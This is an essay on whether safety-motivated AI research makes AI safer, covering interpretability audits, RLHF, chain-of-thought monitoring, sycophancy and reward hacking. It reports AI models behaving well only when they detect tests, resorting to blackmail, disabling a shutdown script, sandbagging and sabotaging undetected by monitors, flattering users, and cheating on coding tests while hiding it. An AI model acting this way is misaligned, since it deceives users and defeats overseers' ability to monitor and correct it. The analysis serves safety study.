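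Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Lindsey's group found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour returned in roughly 8% of cases. The best version of the direction came from comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

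The 8% figure may be an artifact of the method. The direction might relate to misbehaviour as well as to testing, so subtracting it could have caused the blackmail it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doesn't think it is what happened. However, the team also reports that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. The audit is good evidence that the 0% figure was unreliable, but weaker evidence of what the true figure was.

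A third example needed no interpretability tools. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

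This team kept investigating until it found a mundane explanation, though someone who wanted to frighten people about AI would have been tempted to stop at the first result. Its persistence reflects well on its safety motive or its professional habits, either of which would have been enough reason to continue.

The same team was motivated by safety, yet it spent most of a year improving a number that nobody could interpret. It changed course because of a set of tasks at which a method could plainly fail. The team says interpretability researchers, itself included, are strongly biased towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. It also warns against getting "nerd-sniped by interesting but unimportant problems", and Nanda had used the same word, "nerd-sniped", to describe how he started working on modular addition. By the team's new standards, a network that does modular addition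 is too artificial to be a good place to explore, and a project on one would need an unusually convincing case.

The team denies that it took this approach because Google wanted more useful research. It says that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact and that people outside AI companies have recommended the same approach. An outsider can't rule out some influence from Google, because work that makes models easier to monitor and control is also good for business.

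### In defence of curiosity

The pragmatic approach leaves some room for curiosity. Google DeepMind's team recommends exploring freely for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then finding a task that would show whether any resulting insight is real. Its members disagree about how much pure curiosity the field needs, but they think there is currently too much because many researchers enjoy that kind of work most.

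Lindsey's group works more loosely, and the team admits that it has been unusually successful. The team says its work on Sonnet 4.5 began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project began with a vague question about what "the Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent this character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to misuse. A two-week limit might have ended that project. But although the researchers were free to follow their curiosity, somebody had chosen where they would explore. They were studying brand-new models whose internals hardly anyone else could examine, so almost anything they noticed was likely to matter.

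In *In Defense of Curiosity*, David Bau (2025) replied to Nanda that researchers should ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no use. He drew on the history of the telescope. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, could grind lenses that let people with poor sight read again. In 1609, Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, built his own and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He used it to show the Venetian senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks interpretability is at a similar point, as he sees AI as the first example of thinking other than our own that people can take apart.

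A reader called Davi objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had struggled for years with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph. The correction brings him closer to the DeepMind team, which also wants people to explore where they are likely to find something important. They still differ over what counts as important, because Bau thinks a deep question about the mind is important in itself.

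Galileo, like Ngo's examples of Darwin and Newton, is famous for succeeding at explaining nature. Such examples can't show that curiosity is a good way to make AI safer. He had no deadline, and nobody would have been hurt if he had spent ten years on something else.

Bau also worries about harm. He divides his laboratory's work into three parts. One is about detecting when a model's output differs from what it internally represents, which is roughly what the DeepMind team wants. Another, which he considers the most important, is about how people can keep understanding the world when machines do more of the thinking. The third is the pure science he was defending. Fear that AI will make people stupid is a concern about harm, so he is no clearer an example of research without a safety motive than Olah is. The 2022 paper that Nanda credited with activation patching is on Bau's list of pure science,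 and people whose main aim is safety now use the technique routinely.

Ngo made a related objection in a comment under the DeepMind post. He thinks that asking how each project will help, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries, because nobody can foresee the uses of a theory like Newton's or Darwin's. He also fears that work on a goal like stopping models from behaving differently in tests will drift into collecting evidence to persuade politicians. He says that only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability seem robustly good to him. His own table puts both towards its alignment corner.

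Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. He thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo answered that this kind of engineering can reduce the risk only if people get lucky, and that it can also do harm. Shah conceded that any single effort might backfire, but he expects such efforts to reduce the risk substantially together. Both men want to prevent a catastrophe and have spent years thinking about how. Sharing that motive isn't enough to settle which research they should do, because they disagree about how much partial solutions can achieve in combination.

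Another commenter objected that curiosity had driven progress in AI for most of its history, and so had helped cause the danger that everyone in the discussion was worried about. Ngo replied that the early researchers really were trying to understand thinking, and that the field had put this aside to pursue higher scores. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past. The Hyena example suggests that the commenter has a point, since the team's curiosity ("we just want to know!") led directly to a faster architecture.

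The harshest comment came from someone who says he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research priorities, because he doubted it would work. He thinks the field's disappointment was foreseeable, and blames a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Other readers strongly disagreed. But if he is even partly right, a community full of safety-motivated people put too much effort into one approach because someone they admired was working on it.

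### What this means for the four claims

The case counts against claim (a), though it doesn't refute it. Academics had developed probing and activation patching for scientific reasons before the safety-motivated newcomers arrived. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors, the kind of tool Lindsey's group used on Sonnet 4.5, to papers from both communities. A defender of (a) can say that a method makes nothing safer until a person applies it to a danger, and that Lindsey's group did this at a company that says safety is its mission. But the work itself doesn't seem to require fear. A competent engineer whose manager asked whether the 0% could be trusted might have compared the same two prompts.

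The history better supports a weaker form of claim (b), that a safety motive helps a field choose its final goals. Language researchers had many of the tools for years and mostly used them to study grammar. People who worry about what models might hide raised the question of whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test. But those same people also spent years on problems that fascinated them, and the history doesn't support the idea that a safety motive keeps researchers working toward those goals. The DeepMind team needed practical tests to do that.

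Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted in 2024 that if alignment researchers lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, many would leave and some of the funding would go with them, while others would continue out of scientific curiosity. The change of course by Nanda's team has partly confirmed this. Its reason for leaving was a safety motive, which might have been expected to keep people working on a tedious puzzle after curious researchers lost interest. It isn't certain that the new course is right. If AGI arrives in three years, leaving was probably wise. If it takes 20 years and safety turns out to depend on understanding whole networks, the field will benefit from the people who stayed because they liked the problem.

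The case provides very little evidence about claims (c) and (d). Anthropic did use an unwelcome result in its audit, but it gave up little by doing so, and a company may want to know about a faulty test for the sake of its customers and its reputation.

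## Has safety-motivated work made AI more capable?

Safety research on induction heads contributed a little to AI capabilities by informing faster architectures. RLHF probably contributed much more, because companies used it to turn language models into assistants that anyone could use. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, so RLHF is a good test of whether a safety motive is sufficient for a good outcome.

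### How RLHF works

A language model trained only to continue internet text can be unhelpful. If a user asks how to descale a kettle, it may output three more questions about kettles, because lists of questions are common online.

RLHF corrects this by using people's ability to recognise a good answer. Paid labellers see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts what the labellers will choose:

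P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the reward model predicts that 73% of labellers will prefer A. When a labeller picks B, training raises B's score slightly and lowers A's. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates the labellers' taste, so a language model trained hard against it drifts towards answers that it overrates. To limit this, engineers usually subtract a penalty and train for the highest average value of

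r − β·ln(p_new/p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after training. Take β = 0.1. A sensible answer that scores 1.5 and has become 20 times as likely is worth 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. A bizarre answer that the reward model overrates at 2.5, but which has become a million times as likely, is worth only 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano and five co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had people compare pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. With about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip.

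Christiano's safety motive is unusually clear. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as someone who joined OpenAI after his doctorate to research alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to took little interest in these problems because they thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He hoped a working version would change that.

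Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback straight away instead of simulating it. A 2017 prototype with language models wasn't promising enough to scale up, and the team didn't finish its first language project until 2019. Christiano then took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. He left at the start of 2021, while colleagues were applying it.

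The result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power needed for GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, with similar training, a stronger underlying model and a free chat page.

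The small model didn't know more than GPT-3, and RLHF slightly lowered scores on some standard language tests until the team mixed in some of the original training. But ordinary users could do much more with the model. So whether RLHF made AI more capable depends on whether capability means what a model could do in principle or what people can get done with it. Customers and investors pay for the second, so RLHF probably sped up AI mostly by attracting money and attention.

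Developers have since changed every step of the method. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model replaces many of the human labellers by comparing answers against written principles. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For maths and programming, companies increasingly reward correct final answers or code that passes its tests, without needing human preferences. Those preferences still matter for qualities that are harder to test, such as tact.

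### Christiano's defence

Christiano thinks researchers have to build basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. It is difficult to interest people in a problem that RLHF won't fix if nobody has tried RLHF or seen the problem. Several more ambitious proposals, such as training models to debate each other in front of a human judge, also use the same components as RLHF.

He accepts that the work had a downside. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10, and that it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thinks imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well.

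Oliver Habryka disagreed strongly in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the chat format, easy access and a better underlying model mattered more, and that people would soon have discovered anyway how good language models had become.

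Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting $200–500 billion of total investment in AI. Christiano readily accepted that $10 billion was only 2–5% of that total. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most, and partly because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

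Nobody measured any of this, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided a rough test in early 2023, when it became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, argued that the next best method had produced a commercially useless product. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. If the guess is right, Sydney still supports Habryka on one point. Imitation may come close to RLHF on average answers but do much worse at preventing terrible ones, which matter a lot to a company worried about its reputation.

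Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months, and that he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot with it. This suggests the training alone didn't cause the rush. But a commenter points out that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots, so it is less surprising that no outsider built one.

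### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano's defence depends heavily on what other people would have done. He believes that John Schulman, whose team he thinks built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had warned him that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted to see a team unconnected with Christiano develop RLHF independently. That is the right kind of evidence to ask for, but it is hard to find a team that hasn't heard of a method once it is public.

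Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, used Christiano's argument against him. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh harms against benefits. This is a fair reply, but the point about timing applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If RLHF was coming anyway, his work brought both forward by only a limited time. It then did more good than harm only if safety researchers gained more from the extra time than capabilities researchers did.

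*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that progress compounds, so even a small gain in capability now could bring a lethal system forward significantly. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this is false for exponential growth. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5%. Everyone else would have needed about 26 days to make the same gain, so the lethal system arrives about 26 days sooner, whether it was two years away or 20.

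The same is true of any growth of the form dC/dt = f(C), where the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability C. A discovery then only moves the field to a later point on the same curve. Compounding can make things worse only if the discovery also changes the curve, for example by bringing in new competitors. That effect, which Habryka feared from ChatGPT, is a better objection than compounding.

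Christiano also argues that some acceleration now reduces acceleration later. If people underestimate what existing models can do, they will invest less now and rush to invest when they find out. He would rather they found out early, because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that there is no clear line between revealing an existing capability and discovering a new one. It also asks for overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety, since money and prestige already make arguments for doing so attractive. The commenter from DeepMind doubted that these incentives influence alignment researchers much, and said that the people around them reward safety work instead.

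### The estimate of less than 1%

In a comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Christiano estimates that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored spillovers completely, they would accelerate overall AI progress by less than 1%. An extra tenth working on capabilities would accelerate it by perhaps 3%. The attribution to Christiano is based on a reply that refers to "Your early work on human feedback".

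He assumes that extra researchers get in one another's way, so 10% more people produce much less than 10% more progress. He also assumes that progress depends on computing power, which new staff don't supply, and that safety researchers accelerate AI less than capabilities researchers do because they aren't trying to. Together, the two figures imply that an average safety researcher adds less than about a third as much to capabilities as someone hired to advance them. Over a decade of progress, a 1% speed-up saves about five weeks and a 3% speed-up saves about three and a half months.

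Christiano calls this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case can overturn, and RLHF may be such a case. An average is not very informative about a field in which one idea can matter more than hundreds of ordinary papers. Someone who replied to Christiano thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI came from people worried about safety. He answered that clever ideas have mattered less than spending more money on larger models.

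Another commenter wanted researchers to avoid spillovers as a rule, because those who weigh them case by case will be tempted to excuse their own work. The commenter listed topics where research improves safety without making models generally more capable, such as resistance to adversarial attacks and the detection of hidden backdoors. Christiano objected that unreliability is one of the main things keeping companies from using AI, so any work that fixes it will make AI more valuable. He would prefer ten units of safety with one unit of capability to one unit of safety with none.

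The rule would also require a way to identify work without spillovers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the relationship between safety benchmarks and general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as unclear, and sets out to analyse it across many benchmarks. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets generally better, a team can improve the score by training a larger model. Presenting that capability gain as progress in safety would be safetywashing, even if the team sincerely believed it was reducing harm.

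### Did fear of AI start the race?

Christiano thinks safety-minded people accelerated AI almost entirely through projects like the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, in which they deliberately pursued a big capabilities advance. Amodei helped lead the GPT-3 project.

Concern about AI risk also played a part in the founding of three leading companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in an interview the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a new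 competitor to Google, that December. Amodei and several colleagues, who worried about how OpenAI was building AI, later left and in 2021 founded Anthropic, a competitor they presented as devoted to safety.

The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence than a public statement because Altman didn't write it for publication. But Musk was well known to fear AI, so Altman had a reason to stress the danger when seeking his support. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer lists safety among the motives people have attributed to OpenAI, then says that what he sees is "an incredibly ambitious young man". Altman may well have had both motives, since anyone who thinks AI will be the most powerful technology in history has reason both to fear it and to want to be the person who builds it.

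Even if OpenAI's founders were entirely sincere, they sped up the race only if AI would have developed more slowly without them. Researchers at Google with no particular interest in alignment invented the transformer, and Christiano points out that OpenAI's idea of training transformers on large amounts of text was also unrelated to alignment. Powerful language models would probably have been developed anyway. But Christiano also mentions that OpenAI scaled up its language models aggressively, while Google at first decided not to. The founders probably brought the race forward, but nobody has a good estimate of how far. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved slowly for years, or another start-up might have seen the same opportunity.

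The usual reply is that these companies also produced a great deal of safety research. OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF together, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have employed many of the leading interpretability researchers. Anyone who blames concern about AI for the race should also credit that concern for this research. But it deserves less credit if the research mainly reduces dangers that the same companies created. The companies also came to depend on investors, who need not share the founders' motives. Christiano notes that Anthropic trained a chatbot much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out and kept it for research, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He blames companies that deliberately create hype more than he blames safety researchers whose work makes a product better.

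### Should safety researchers work at these companies?

Some critics go further and say that safety researchers shouldn't work at these companies. The forum post that calls technical safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic harmful in expectation gives several reasons besides commercial spillover. Research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can move safety researchers to product work and may fire those who refuse. Working long hours among well-paid colleagues can distort researchers' judgement of the risk. A respected safety team also helps the company attract idealistic engineers, reassure customers and lobby politicians.

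Good safety research can also lead a company to release a product it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a household robot only if the chance of a disaster is below 1%, though the public would want a much lower limit. The chance is 2% at first, so the company doesn't release the robot. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 0.9%, and the company starts selling. The robot is safer, but the public's risk from it has risen from zero to 0.9%. This argument fails if competition would have pushed the company to release the robot at 2% anyway.

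The main reply is that somebody else would take the job. A commenter on the post expects the replacement to be less skilled and less concerned about safety. The commenter adds that beliefs spread within organisations, so a company without worried staff will probably become less worried. The commenter also thinks even capabilities jobs may be worth taking, partly because colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's warnings more easily than those of an engineer who builds the systems.

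This reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. Let X be the harm from one unit of capability spillover, measured in units of safety. In each pair of invented numbers below, the first is the safety a person produces and the second is the spillover.

| Who would otherwise do the job | Safety-motivated researcher | Replacement | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone less concerned | 10, 1 | 4, 1 | 6 |
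| Nobody | 10, 1 | 0, 0 | 10 − X |
| Someone nearly as careful but less useful to the product team | 10, 3 | 8, 1 | 2 − 2X |

Joining helps in the first case whatever X is. In the second, where the company can't otherwise fill the job, joining does harm if X is above 10. In the third, it does harm if X is above 1. The researcher can be equally sincere in all three cases, which differ in who else is available and what the company does with the work.

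The table leaves out the company's reputation, which may depend on the combined choices of many people. One researcher who turns down a job has almost no effect on it, but if most of the field refused these jobs, the companies would lose skilled staff and some public trust. They would also lose the people most likely to notice a danger. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has considered these objections and still lists jobs at AI companies, including some outside safety. Its critics reply that many readers will see the advertisement without reading the warnings about the employer.

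## Has work on better products made AI safer?

Product work can improve safety. A customer who pays for a coding assistant wants it to follow instructions, keep to its task and report honestly whether the code works. A company that wants to keep this customer has to fix the assistant when it fails at any of these, even if nobody on the team worries about catastrophe. Critics who want safety researchers to stay away from AI companies fear the reverse effect, that safety work ends up improving products.

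*Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, mentions a cynical version of this argument, in which "alignment" now mostly means "business alignment", or fitting models to people's preferences about code completion, summaries and copy-editing. Some people give this as a reason not to work on alignment. Ren and colleagues distrust such intuitive arguments, whichever side they support. But if this one is even partly true, companies will pay for a good deal of alignment without anyone having to persuade them.

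AI companies will mainly pay to fix faults that customers notice. Suppose a coding assistant deletes the wrong file in one job out of 50. A customer who runs 200 jobs a month will lose about four files a month and complain. If it happens in one job out of a million, the same customer would lose a file about once every 400 years. Customers together may run millions of jobs a day, so the total harm can still be large, but no single customer has much reason to pay extra for an assistant without the fault.

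Customers are even less likely to complain about a fault they can't see. If the assistant fakes its test results convincingly, the job seems to have gone well. Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. Someone who buys a model to write malware will be satisfied when it complies.

### Chain of thought

Researchers found in the early 2020s that language models solve harder problems if they write out their intermediate steps. Companies then trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before answering. This made the models more capable and also gave people something to read when they wanted to know what a model was doing.

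*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and information from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a network has 60 layers and each can do one step of reasoning, a problem with 600 successive steps needs at least ten passes, with tokens written in between. For hard enough tasks, the model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning. It often does so on easier tasks too, though it doesn't have to.

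Companies also tended to reward reasoning models for their final answers, regardless of the chain of thought. This put little pressure on the models to make their reasoning look good, and some wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. An automatic monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch some misbehaviour that it would miss if it read only the model's actions.

Korbak and colleagues warn that this benefit is fragile. Longer training on final answers alone may make models' reasoning less readable as English. Training a model to keep its reasoning short or inoffensive may make the text a worse guide to how it reached its answer. New architectures may let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. The commercial pressure that produced readable reasoning could also remove it, because several of these changes could make a product cheaper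 or more pleasant to use.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that companies measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. If training makes the reasoning less readable, for example, a company could go back to an earlier version. The paper stops short of recommending that companies show the reasoning to users, because embarrassing passages would create pressure to train the model to sound safe. It also advises against preserving readable reasoning in every case, since some training that makes reasoning less readable might improve alignment enough to outweigh the loss.

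The people who asked for this were mostly safety researchers, including Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, but they also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who has to think about his company's capabilities as well. Their stated reason was safety. Others soon took up the measurement problem, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a second model score how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the reasoning it covers. So the benefit came from researchers who wanted better performance, while the warnings that it might disappear came mostly from people who worried about misbehaviour. This fits the weaker form of claim (b), that a safety motive helps a field choose its goals.

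Companies also have product reasons to read a model's chain of thought. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer would want to know why. OpenAI says that monitoring chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo.

Neither reason was enough to preserve the full benefit. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT‑5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The model's system card, a longer safety document,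 calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to the technology news site The Stack.

OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide its behaviour. It also thinks Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging system relies on the chain of thought, some of that improvement could come from Astra revealing less there. The two findings would be easier to interpret together if the flags depended only on what the model did.

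OpenAI describes preserving readable reasoning as a core goal of its research. It also runs misalignment monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes a lot of computing power. So the company has been willing to devote computing power to safety, but it released Astra despite the loss of monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job that companies now give it.

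Astra's architecture may make this harder for the whole industry. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used "looped transformers", which send information through the same layers several times before writing a token, so the model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A standard would address a problem that one company's good intentions can't, since a company that gives up a more efficient design alone may lose customers to competitors that keep it.

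### The update that flattered people

Readable reasoning was a fortunate side effect of a better product, but product work can also make models less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in an attempt to make it more responsive to users. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

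OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers to the scores that steer the model during reinforcement learning. The votes are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the votes, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery under control.

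An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' votes give them 5 and 9. If only the main reward counts, the honest answer scores higher. If the votes have a weight of 40%, the honest answer gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, so training favours flattery. This happens whenever the votes' weight is above one-third. Several small changes could each look harmless but together push the total past that point, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened.

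The update then passed most of the company's checks. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy that could delay a release. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

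OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a company with that many users finds out about a common fault very quickly.

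OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and poor personality block a release, even when it couldn't measure them exactly and users liked the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation thin but was delighted with the second. He compared it to a good report on a service outage, though here the fault was in the AI's personality.

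Fixing the flattery was like fixing an outage, in that it took competent engineers and embarrassed managers but no fear of catastrophe. The cause was less similar, because customers don't enjoy an outage, whereas many of them liked the flattering answers, at least at first. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a statement in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company that looks further ahead may find that flattery drives customers away, but it may also find that a little flattery helps keep them.

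It is unclear whether a stronger safety motive would have stopped the release. The testers who had doubts were designers with good intuitions about the model's behavior, and their complaint was partly about taste. Someone worried about people in distress might have asked whether the model encouraged bad decisions, and given managers a more definite concern to weigh. OpenAI's promised changes are meant to make that question a routine part of testing, whoever the testers are.

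### Cheating on coding tasks

Cheating seems much easier for a company to take seriously, since no customer wants code that passes its tests without working. It is also reward hacking, one of the dangers that led Nanda's team to study modular addition. If product incentives can fix any safety problem, they should be able to fix this one.

Work on better products had not made AI safer by 2026. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests for cheating with coding tasks that no model can complete honestly, so any pass means that the model cheated. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. METR (June 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT‑5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the results, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the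 problem.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited bugs in the testing software, extracted solutions it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR estimated the length of tasks Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

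Results for a different model give some grounds for optimism. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of test results for Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20% and 37.5%, respectively. Even the newer model's 20% rate would still frustrate customers who had explicitly forbidden cheating.

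Developers usually begin by removing opportunities to cheat. Coding models often train on real bugs that somebody has already fixed, and a model can pass the tests by finding the published fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes deleting logs and leftover files that could reveal the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) recommends removing later changes from a project's history and cutting off the internet when the task doesn't need it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the tests in a separate environment, so that changes a model has made to its own environment don't carry over. A second model also checks passing work for cheating, and work that passed by cheating gets no reward.

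Xiaomi's report justifies this work on product grounds, because cheating raises scores without improving performance. That reason was enough to produce sensible precautions. Besides limiting opportunities to cheat during training, the precautions have a longer-term benefit, since a model that is never rewarded for cheating is less likely to learn that cheating works.

But a model can still learn to cheat in ways that the checks miss. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds one time in ten, an undetected cheat always scores a full point, and a detected one scores zero. Cheating then scores higher on average unless the checks catch more than 90% of it. If a detected cheat loses a point instead, the checks only have to catch more than 45%. On an impossible task, an honest attempt always scores zero, so if detected cheats also score zero, cheating scores higher on average unless the checks catch every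 case.

Experiments on small models suggest that the best time to intervene is before the model learns to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several fixes in a purpose-built test setting. Removing every example of cheating from the early training data kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, and the model still learned to do the task. Penalties also worked fairly well, and the benefit carried over to other tests. A heavier penalty reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Both fixes require knowing which attempts were cheating, which is easy in a test setting and much harder in a large product.

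*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) takes another approach, reducing how much the model learns from attempts that look like cheating and earn a high reward. This substantially reduced cheating in two small Qwen models while their coding performance recovered. The method draws on representation engineering, which uses a network's internal activity to understand or change its behaviour, so studying models' internals may have helped make a product both better and safer.

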